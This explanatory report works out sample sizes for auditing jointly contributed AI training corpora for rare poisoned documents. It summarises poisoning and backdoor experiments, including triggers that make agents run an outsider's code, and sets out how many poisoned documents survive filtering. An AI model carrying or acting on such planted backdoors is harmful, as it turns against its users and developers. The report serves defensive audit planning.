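# Random sampling audits for rare poisoned documents in jointly contributed AI training data

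## What is a sampling audit of training data, and what is it looking for?

In a sampling audit of training data, an auditor draws documents at random from the text an AI model learns from, reads them, and looks for any that someone planted to corrupt the model. The auditor reads only a sample because the full dataset is far too large to read carefully. But the planted documents may be extremely rare, perhaps a few hundred in a billion, so even a sample large enough for most purposes can easily miss all of them.

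Such an audit is most clearly needed when several parties supply the text. Suppose a group of states or institutions agrees to train one model together. Each member, or contributor, supplies text from its libraries, courts, newspapers or websites, and a joint team merges it all into a single training corpus. No member can read more than a small fraction of what the others sent, because there is too much of it and much of it will be in languages that the member's staff do not know. A contributor may be acting in bad faith, or may unknowingly have passed on text from sources that somebody else had tampered with. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, advises organisations to accept that any large dataset may contain hostile content, especially as its sources become more scattered.

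### Do such consortia exist?

Latam-GPT, a regional language model for Latin America led by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, is trained on text from many institutions. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) counted more than 30 institutions supplying text, and mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the materials. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that about 60 institutions from 15 countries were taking part by October 2026. The model is far from the frontier. *What is Latam-GPT* (De Santos Pascual, 2026) put its funding at $550,000 and cited Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile, who sees no chance of it competing with the large global models.

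States are still only planning to train frontier models together. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed that mid-sized countries pool computing power, talent and data to build a competitive model. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched a similar project, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists data among the resources the partners will pool and promises more than €1 billion in initial funding. The initiative's laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its stated ambitions go beyond large language models, so it may never train one on text from all its members. The member acting in bad faith is hypothetical, and nothing here is an accusation against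 any of these projects.

Some joint projects share no text. In federated learning, which banks use to train common fraud detectors, each institution trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, calls this "data availability without data visibility" because the central server cannot check what the members trained on. A sampling audit only works if someone is allowed to read the text, so it suits a consortium that pools its text or whose members at least give an auditor access to it.

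### Documents, poison and triggers

A document is one unit of text as the corpus stores it, such as a web page, a court decision or a book. A poisoned document is a training document that someone wrote or altered so that the trained model learns a behaviour its developers did not intend. Often this behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

As a harmless example, a model might answer cooking questions normally but write the recipe in rhyme whenever the question contains the words "seven green umbrellas". The phrase is the trigger, the rhyming is the backdoor, and the documents that taught the model to do this are the poisoned documents. A tester could ask the model a million ordinary cooking questions and notice nothing, because no ordinary question contains the phrase. The main reason to examine the data as well as the model is that the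 auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger and only needs to come across one of the poisoned documents.

Members of a consortium of states would worry about planted behaviours more harmful than rhyming. *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses backdoors together with secret loyalties, meaning a model's hidden disposition to serve one party's interests. The arithmetic of sampling depends on how many documents carry the planted behaviour and whether someone reading one would notice, and it is the same whatever the behaviour is.

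### How large is a corpus?

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, supplies the raw material for many corpora. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that one such copy contains 2.10 billion web pages from 40.8 million hosts, gathered in a little over two weeks. About 479 million of the addresses were new, so even an auditor who had cleared every earlier crawl would still have had that many pages to check.

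Developers filter these crawls heavily, combine many of them and add other sources. They usually report the size of the result in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and less often in documents. For Dolma, an open English-language corpus, both are known at least roughly. *Dolma* (Soldaini et al., 2024) reports three trillion tokens, and *OLMo* (Groeneveld et al., 2024) reports billions of documents. An average document is therefore very roughly a thousand tokens long, or about 750 English words.

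More recent training runs are larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the first training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 8 trillion for SmolLM3, both open models. *ALIA-40b Model Card* reports 9.37 trillion for a model developed in Spain that covers 35 European languages and computer code. At a thousand tokens per document, these totals equal about six to nine billion documents, or fewer if the developers used some of the text more than once.

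A thousand tokens per document is only an average, and a consortium's documents can be much longer. The first version of Latam-GPT drew on nearly 3 million documents and about 70 billion tokens, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. That is more than 23,000 tokens per document, presumably because many of them are books. An auditor would have far fewer documents to sample from, but each would take much longer to read, and a short planted passage could be deep inside a long document. Comparisons of audits by the number of documents read should therefore account for document length.

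### The reference case

The reference case throughout is a corpus of 1 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or about a trillion tokens in total. It contains 250 poisoned documents, or one in four million. In experiments published in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Reference case |
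|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | N | Number of documents in the body of text under audit | 1 billion |
| Poison count | D | Number of poisoned documents in that corpus | 250 |
| Sample size | n | Number of documents the auditor draws and reads | The auditor's choice |
| Sampling fraction | f | n divided by N, the share of the corpus that the auditor reads | Follows from n |
| Selection probability | – | Chance that at least one poisoned document is in the sample | Depends on n and on the method of drawing |
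| Detection probability (power) | – | Chance that the auditor draws at least one poisoned document and the reader recognises it, given that D are present | At most the selection probability |

The reader in the last row is whoever judges the drawn documents, a person or an AI model.

A billion documents is a modest corpus by current standards, less than half of one monthly crawl. The smaller size makes the auditor's job easier, because the same 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of six billion would be only one in 24 million. But even a billion documents are too many for people to read. At three minutes each, they would take one person 50 million hours, or about 25,000 years of full-time work.

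The poison count, D, is an assumption, because the auditor doesn't know how many poisoned documents there are, or whether there are any. Setting D = 250 means that the audit should be able to catch an attack of that size. The more poisoned documents an attack uses, the easier it is to catch.

If an auditor samples one million documents, the sampling fraction f is 0.1%, and the sample contains on average f × D = 0.001 × 250 = 0.25 poisoned documents. The selection probability is slightly lower, at about 22%, because a few of the possible samples contain two or more poisoned documents, and the average counts every one of those documents while the probability counts each sample only once. Someone therefore has to read a million documents for roughly a one-in-five chance that the sample includes a poisoned one, and may not recognise it.

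### Finding one bad item is not the same as estimating a share

This result may surprise people who know sampling from opinion polls or quality control. A poll of a few thousand people gives a good picture of a country almost regardless of its population, so they may expect a sample of a few thousand documents to do the same for a corpus.

A random sample of 10,000 documents is large enough to estimate what share of a corpus is bad, and so to decide whether a contributor's delivery is good enough to use. If an auditor reads 10,000 randomly drawn documents and finds that 200 are spam, the estimate is that 2% of the corpus is spam, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. The margin would be practically the same if the corpus were ten times as large.

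An auditor who wants to find at least one of the 250 poisoned documents using the same sample of 10,000 will almost certainly find none. The sample contains 0.0025 of them on average, so the chance that it contains any is about one in 400. If the auditor finds none, and would have recognized any poisoned document in the sample, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of the corpus is poisoned. In a corpus of a billion documents, 0.03% is 300,000 documents, which is 1,200 times the number in the reference case.

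Both statements about the sample are correct, but a small share of poisoned documents is not evidence that there is no backdoor. The harm from spam is roughly proportional to its share of the corpus, whereas 250 documents may be enough to create a fully working backdoor, even if they are a tiny part of the text.

Election audits check a total rather than search for rare items. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots to see whether the reported winner really won. Unless the race is very close, a few misread ballots among millions do not change the answer. An auditor of training data can draw samples the way election officials do, but cannot use the same sample sizes.

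### Three ways to miss the poison

An audit of a poisoned corpus can fail because the sample contains no poisoned documents. The selection probability measures this risk, which is about 78% in the reference case with a sample of one million documents. The auditor can reduce it by drawing a larger sample, or by sampling more heavily from the parts of the corpus where poison is more likely.

An audit can also fail after drawing a poisoned document, if the reader passes it as harmless. Web text is full of odd pages, and one about umbrellas and rhyming soup recipes would not stand out much. Seeing several such pages side by side would help, but in the reference case, a sample of a million documents has under a 3% chance of including two or more poisoned ones. The reader therefore usually has to recognise a poisoned document from that document alone.

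The remaining way an audit can fail is for the poisoned documents to be missing from the sampling frame, the fixed list of documents from which the auditor draws the sample. A missing document can't be selected, however large the sample. Election officials face the same problem with the ballot manifest, their list of ballots. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) notes that they fix the manifest before the draw. A complete, fixed list is harder to make for a training corpus than for a stack of ballots, for several reasons.

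One difficulty is that the corpus changes before training. The Dolma pipeline, for example, filtered text by language, quality and content, removed duplicates and mixed the sources. A list made before these steps includes many documents that the model never sees and omits any that are added later. The sampling frame should therefore describe the text as it goes into training. It should also record the exact text rather than only web addresses. The TrojAI report warns that whoever controls a source that a training pipeline fetches data from can insert poisoned content at any time, so the auditor might read one version of a page while the model trains on another.

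Training also has more than one stage. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens initially, 3.2 trillion more in later stages, and then 37.5 billion in post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. An audit of the initial corpus covers none of this later text. It also doesn't cover what a model learned before the consortium began working with it. Brookings described Latam-GPT as built on Llama 3, a model from the US company Meta, so part of its training came from a corpus that Latam-GPT's contributors did not assemble and cannot list.

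Finally, some of the text may not exist yet when the auditor draws the sample. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, those users are in effect contributors too, and *AI Integrity* identifies this as a way to poison a model without access to the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* also describes an attack in which an adversary trains a corrupted model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one, which requires no documents in the consortium's corpus. It recommends guarding against this with checksums, short codes computed from the model's files that show whether anyone has replaced them.

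## How many poisoned documents does an attack need?

The poison count, D, influences the audit more than any other number. The best available guide to D is the number of documents that attacks have needed in experiments. Until 2025, researchers usually reported the amount of poison as a share of the training text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. Three of the four behaviours they planted still had a measurable effect after ordinary post-training. The exception was a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals of harmful requests. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, persisted even at 0.001%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated two of these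 attacks and again set the doses as shares, 0.1% and 0.01%.

If every attack needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, auditing would be easy. In the reference case, 0.1% is a million documents, and a random sample of 3,000 would contain three poisoned documents on average. But if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, it gets harder to find as other contributors add harmless ones.

### The 250-document result

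Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which of the two is correct. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which were again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

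They measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. If adding the trigger to a prompt raises the perplexity of the output by 50, the text is already visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when their share was more than twenty times smaller.

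With 250 poisoned documents, the attack had the least effect on the smallest model. In Anthropic's charts, that model's perplexity began to climb only late in training and ended about 240 higher, compared with 400 to 500 for the larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart. So 250 is probably not far above the minimum for this behaviour, which lies somewhere between 100 and 250.

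The poisoned documents in these experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so all 250 came to about 420,000 tokens, the length of three or four novels.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen. In another test, they trained the model on batches of only poisoned documents after about a quarter, half or nearly all of its normal training. Each time, the backdoor worked within about four batches, or roughly 4,000 documents. That is far more than 250, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because poison concentrated in a few training steps needed more documents than poison spread thinly.

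Attacks on fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller and more selective dataset, needed even fewer poisoned documents. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A consortium that also pools its fine-tuning data should therefore assume a smaller D for that data. But it may not need to sample the data at all, because people could read all 100,000 examples in about 5,000 hours at three minutes each.

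### Does the size of the corpus really not matter?

In the main experiments, the model and the corpus mostly grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, while larger corpora dilute the poisoned ones, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range and for the two smaller models. The fine-tuning results are better evidence of the effect of dilution, because the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold for the same model and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

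Research on memorisation suggests instead that a text's share of the corpus matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, some once and others up to 256 times. For the same number of insertions, models trained on the larger corpus memorised a text less well. But recalling a text is different from acting on a trigger, and the two may not follow the same rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage to a model's quality rises as a power of the poisoned share, so it doesn't seem to depend on a fixed count either.

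Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples, and it never showed the planted behaviour. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model showed the behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this effect, and neither did adding clean data, however much, when there were too few poisoned examples. These were fine-tuning experiments, and nobody has shown the same effect in a corpus of billions of documents. Even so, if an auditor trains a small test model on a single contributor's delivery and sees nothing wrong, that does not show the delivery is harmless once it is merged with the rest.

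For backdoors with a trigger, there is better evidence that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents than that it needs a constant share of the training data. A constant number is also the safer assumption for an auditor, because if adding clean data does weaken the attack, the attacker has to plant more documents and is easier to catch.

### More harmful behaviour took far more documents

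A consortium of states has more to fear from a model that acts against its users than from one that produces gibberish after a trigger, which is mostly a nuisance. The experiment closest to the more harmful case needed much more poisoned data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a partly poisoned corpus. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to respond to a trigger with a command that would run an outsider's code on the user's machine. The researchers then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. They gave the agents about 1,000 tasks containing the trigger, with 32 tries at each, and counted the attack as successful on a task if the command appeared in at least one try.

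With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of tasks with one trigger and 10.5% with another. In a single try, the command appeared 50.9% of the time with the first trigger and 1.8% with the second. The way the documents were written mattered as much as the trigger. With a different kind of document, but the same share of poisoned data and the first trigger, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of tasks. D therefore depends partly on the attacker's skill, and an attacker with a better design than any published one might need fewer documents.

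Each poisoned document was about 200 tokens long, so 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the more effective trigger and the second is for the less effective one. Both were measured after all post-training, with 32 tries per task. A dash means they did not run that combination.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
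|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / – |
| 2,500 | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / – | – / 1.4% |
| 50,000 | – / 0.6% | – / 20.8% | – / 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 13.1% / 2.1% | 51.9% / 4.0% | 92.7% / 10.5% |

The bottom row gives averages of three runs, and every other figure is from a single run. At the lower doses, the two smaller models also had smaller corpora of 15 billion and 40 billion tokens.

The top row is not directly comparable with the 250-document result, because the doses differed. The 250 documents in the top row achieved nothing in any of the five runs, but at 200 tokens each they contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The 2,500-document runs are a closer match in tokens, and the attack barely worked there either. The command appeared at least once on 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never appeared on the same tasks without the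 trigger, so the effect seems real but is very weak.

The 50,000-document row is weak evidence. The middle model reached 20.8%, five times its average with 500,000 documents. Chance may explain much of this difference, since even with 500,000 documents, the largest model's three runs using the less effective trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

The biggest gap in the table is for the more effective trigger on the largest model. The trigger failed completely with 250 poisoned documents and almost always worked with 500,000, but nobody has tested any number in between. The attack could become dangerous anywhere in that range.

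### Does the planted behaviour survive later training?

Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Training against the behaviour weakened it much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what has been planted can't choose examples so precisely.

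Planted preferences also fade after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

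For the agents, by contrast, post-training made the attack more effective. With the more effective trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 30% of tasks before post-training and 92% after its first stage. The rate rose because the model learned the conversational format of the tasks only in that stage. Two more stages made almost no difference. A plausible reason the backdoor survived is that ordinary post-training keeps exercising a model's general opinions but never shows it the trigger, so nothing corrects the planted response. An auditor should not count on post-training to remove a backdoor.

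### How many must a contributor deliver?

If the audit covers the final training text, a contributor may have delivered many more poisoned documents than D, because developers filter what they receive. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text survives filtering by simulating the planting of short texts in the comment sections of web pages and running the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open corpus.

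| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The planted text is still there after extraction from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained the planted text, and all five let through 0.13%. An outsider who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. A consortium member hands over its files directly, so it skips the first two steps. If the 5.5% applied to its raw text, the member would have to deliver about 4,500 poisoned documents (250 / 0.055) for 250 to survive.

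An attacker could easily need to deliver fewer than 4,500 documents. The filters were designed to remove poor web pages, not to detect poison, and pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. A well-edited court decision or textbook would pass much more often. A multilingual consortium would not use an English filter, and the other two steps alone would let through nearly 14%, which lowers the number to about 1,800. If the consortium accepts deliveries as already clean and does not filter them, the attacker needs to deliver only the 250 documents that must reach the corpus.

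If the filters remove poisoned and harmless documents at the same rate, the proportion of poisoned documents is the same before and after filtering. For a sample of a given size, an auditor is then just as likely to draw a poisoned document from the filtered data as from the raw deliveries, even though the raw deliveries contain more of them.

Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The 250-document result used gibberish-type poison, which would be among the least likely kinds to survive rewriting.

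### Do copies count?

Each copy that stays in the corpus counts as a separate document when calculating the chance that a sample includes a poisoned one, because the auditor could draw any of them. It is less clear whether 250 copies of one text have the same effect on a model as 250 different texts, since none of these experiments compared the two in a backdoor attack.

Research on memorisation suggests that repetition matters a good deal. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined texts that occurred between 2 and 900 times in a training corpus and found that the rate at which models reproduced them rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, cites a 2024 result by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-copies add to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones. Graf and colleagues used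 only 40 different texts in each experiment on preferences, so even their lowest dose for the largest model, about 520,000 tokens, must have repeated each text more than a hundred times. That dose shifted the model's preference by 11 percentage points before instruction tuning.

Developers usually remove exact copies before training, which lowers both D and the strength of the attack. Repetition during training makes the audit harder because an attacker may need fewer documents. If the developers train on a trusted source four times, 63 poisoned documents in it give the model about 250 exposures. If repeated exposures count in full, D would be 63 for that source. To be safe, an auditor should ask how many times the training run will use each source and divide the assumed poison count by that number.

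### Planning values

Four values of D cover the range of the evidence. The last column uses the 5.5% survival rate to show how many poisoned documents a contributor would have had to deliver.

| Poison count (D) | In the reference case | Evidence | Delivered at 5.5% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 4 million | Produced gibberish after a trigger at every size up to 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues); no effect on agents in five runs (Hu and colleagues) | 4,500 |
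| 2,500 | 1 in 400,000 | Harmful commands on 0% to 1.4% of tasks in four single runs (Hu and colleagues) | 45,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Harmful commands on 0.6% to 20.8% of tasks in three single runs (Hu and colleagues) | 910,000 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Harmful commands on 10.5% or 92.7% of tasks at 4 billion parameters, depending on the trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 9.1 million |

Finding 250 poisoned documents is a demanding test for an audit, but 250 is not the best guess at how many a hostile state would plant. Of the numbers tested in training from scratch, it was the smallest that worked, and the behaviour was easy to teach and of little use to a state. For a backdoor that makes an agent do harm, the published results point to tens or hundreds of thousands of documents, though a wide range of counts remains untested. Using 500,000 also assumes that such a backdoor depends on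 the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues did not test the two separately. If the share matters, an attack on a trillion-token corpus would need about 5 million of their short documents.

All of these experiments are much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest model in the 2025 experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the newer experiments are smaller. The reference corpus is almost four times that size. Developers also now train small models on far more text than the experiments used. Olmo 3 7B saw nearly 6 trillion tokens in its first stage, or about 850 per parameter, while Souly and colleagues never went above 40 per parameter. If dilution matters anywhere, it should matter for models trained on this much text, and an attacker would need more documents. Larger model size may help the attacker,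 since the success rate in Hu and colleagues' agents rose from 13.1% with the smallest model to 92.7% with the largest, using the same 500,000 documents.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It is also unknown how the effect of poisoned documents changes in the extra stage that many developers now add late in training, when they give more weight to their best sources. In a consortium, those sources may well be the library and court documents that members supply.

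## How many documents must be read if every document is equally likely to be drawn?

Once an auditor has chosen a poison count to guard against, they can calculate how many documents to read. The simplest design is uniform sampling, in which every document in the sampling frame has the same chance of entering the sample. Suppose for now that nobody tampers with the draw and that the reader recognises every poisoned document. The audit then fails only if the sample contains no poisoned documents, so the selection probability equals the detection probability.

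### The chance of drawing none

The easiest approach is to calculate the chance of missing every poisoned document and subtract it from 1. If an auditor draws five documents from a corpus of ten, three of them poisoned, there are 252 possible draws, and 21 of them contain only harmless documents. The chance of a miss is therefore 21/252, or 8.3%, and the selection probability, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, is 91.7%. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) uses the same numbers for a survey of ten customers. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probabilities when someone draws items from a finite set without putting any back.

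For a corpus of any size, the formula is:

chance of a miss = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b documents out of a. With a billion documents and a sample of a million, these numbers have millions of digits, but there is an easier way to get the same answer. Suppose the auditor first marks n places in the list as the sample, and the D poisoned documents are then placed in the list at random. The first falls outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − n − 1 of the remaining N − 1 places are outside the sample, so the second also falls outside with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing this way for all D documents and multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the sample misses every one. In the small example, this is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, which is again 8.3%.

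In the reference case there are 250 of these factors, and they are almost identical. With a sample of a million documents, the first is 0.999 and the last is 0.99899999975. Treating them all as equal to the first, which is 1 − f, gives a much simpler formula:

selection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^D

When f is small, 1 − f is very close to e^(−f), where e is the constant 2.718. Since f is n/N, the formula becomes:

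selection probability ≈ 1 − e^(−nD/N)

The quantity nD/N is the average number of poisoned documents in a sample. For a sample of a million, the two formulas give 22.13% and 22.12%. They are much less accurate for the ten-document corpus, where they give 87.5% and 77.7% instead of the exact 91.7%. Both always understate the selection probability, so they are conservative.

The first formula is exact if the auditor instead includes each document independently with probability f, so that the sample size varies. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* allows both this method and fixed-size sampling, and shows that their chances of catching a bad item can differ. If half of 100 items are bad, a sample of exactly one item has a 50% chance of containing a bad one. Giving each item a 1% chance of being included lowers this to 39.5%, because the sample is often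 empty. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the difference is negligible.

### From a target to a sample size

Let β be the chance of a miss that the auditor is willing to accept, such as 0.05 for a selection probability of 95%. Setting (1 − f)^D equal to β and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The exponential version gives n ≈ N × ln(1/β)/D, where ln is the natural logarithm. For β = 0.05, ln(1/β) is 2.996, so there is a convenient shortcut for 95%:

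n ≈ 3N/D

The sample has to be large enough to contain three poisoned documents on average. Even then, about one sample in twenty will contain none.

In the reference case, with 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the full formula gives these sample sizes:

| Selection probability | Documents to read | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 million | 0.09% |
| 50% | 2.8 million | 0.28% |
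| 90% | 9.2 million | 0.92% |
| 95% | 11.9 million | 1.19% |
| 99% | 18.3 million | 1.83% |
| 99.9% | 27.3 million | 2.73% |

Each additional 2.8 million documents read roughly halves the chance of drawing no poisoned document. The first 2.8 million raise the chance of drawing at least one from zero to about 50%, while going from 95% to 99% takes another 6.3 million.

The approximations hardly matter at this scale. For 95%, an exact calculation gives a sample only one or two documents smaller than the formula does. The shortcut gives 12 million, which is less than 1% too many, but it fails when there are only a handful of poisoned documents. With three, it gives a sample as large as the whole corpus, although reading 63% of the corpus would be enough.

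### What a smaller sample can find

Most auditors will start from the number of documents they can read. The next table gives the selection probability in a corpus of a billion documents for four sample sizes and four poison counts.

| Documents read | D = 250 | D = 2,500 | D = 50,000 | D = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 22% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
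| 1 million | 22% | 92% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 92% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The same percentages recur because, for a given corpus, the result depends almost entirely on n × D. Having ten times as many poisoned documents in the corpus helps the auditor about as much as reading ten times as many documents.

A sample of 10,000 documents is very unlikely to include any of 250 poisoned documents but almost certain to include at least one of 500,000, so the value of a modest audit depends mostly on which kind of attack the consortium wants to detect.

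The auditor may also guess D wrongly. A sample of 11.9 million documents has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document if there are 250 of them. The chance is 99.7% if there are 500 and 70% if there are 100. It is 53% if there are 63, which might be enough for an attack if the developers train on the source four times. An audit planned for too high a poison count therefore loses power gradually and can still be useful.

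### Sample sizes for larger corpora

The next table gives the number of documents to read for a selection probability of 95%, rounded to three figures.

| Poison count (D) | Share of the corpus to read | N = 1 billion | N = 5 billion | N = 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29.5 million | 148 million | 295 million |
| 250 | 1.19% | 11.9 million | 59.6 million | 119 million |
| 500 | 0.597% | 5.97 million | 29.9 million | 59.7 million |
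| 2,500 | 0.120% | 1.20 million | 5.99 million | 12.0 million |
| 50,000 | 0.00599% | 59,900 | 300,000 | 599,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.000599% | 5,990 | 30,000 | 59,900 |

For a given poison count, an auditor must read the same share of the corpus whatever its size, so the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the corpus. Suppose an auditor plans to read 11.9 million documents from the reference corpus, and the other contributors then add four billion harmless ones. If the auditor does not enlarge the sample, the selection probability falls from 95% to 45%.

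This happens only if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. If it needed a fixed share, the attacker would have to plant more as the corpus grew, and the same sample size would always be enough. For the agent backdoor, a fixed share would mean about 5 million short documents in a corpus of a billion, or 0.5%. Reading about 600 documents would then give a 95% chance of selecting at least one poisoned document, whether the corpus held one billion documents or ten billion.

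### Plant inspectors look for a share

Inspectors who check imported plants for pests usually want to know whether the infested share of a shipment is too high. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with more than 180 members, has a standard for this, ISPM 31, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008). Under this standard, inspectors choose a "level of detection", the smallest infested share they want to be able to catch.

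To detect an infestation of 1% with 95% confidence, an inspector must check 258 units in a shipment of 1,000, 294 in a shipment of 10,000 and 298 in a shipment of 200,000 or more. The number levels off because each unit drawn from a large shipment has a 1% chance of being infested, so the chance of missing the infestation after checking n units is about 0.99^n, which does not depend on the shipment size N.

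For the same reason, IPPC warns that inspecting a fixed percentage of each shipment gives inconsistent results. If 10% of units are infested, an inspector who checks 2% of a 100-unit shipment examines only two units and has a 19% chance of finding the infestation. In a shipment of 3,000, the same rule requires checking 60 units, which gives a 99.8% chance. A training course from NAPPO, the North American plant-health organisation, calls percentage sampling "not technically defensible". However, a fixed percentage is the right rule for an auditor looking for a fixed number of poisoned documents. Reading 1.19% of the corpus gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus holds one billion or ten billion documents.

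The IPPC's sample-size tables can serve both purposes. Ten infested units are 1% of a shipment of 1,000, 0.5% of a shipment of 2,000, and 0.1% of a shipment of 10,000, and the tables cover all three levels.

| Units in the shipment | Sample to find a 1% infestation | Sample to find ten infested units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 2,000 | 277 | 517 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |

All these samples are for 95% confidence. In the last column, the inspector always checks about 26% of the shipment. The standard notes that a fixed level of detection can let more infested units through in larger shipments, and suggests varying the level if a country wants to limit how many get through. Plant inspectors sometimes face the same problem as data auditors, because a single pest that breeds after arrival could matter as much in a large shipment as in a small one.

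### Nuclear inspectors look for an amount

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspections often aim to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For most plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The amount needed for a bomb does not depend on the size of the store it comes from, just as the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may not depend on the size of the corpus.

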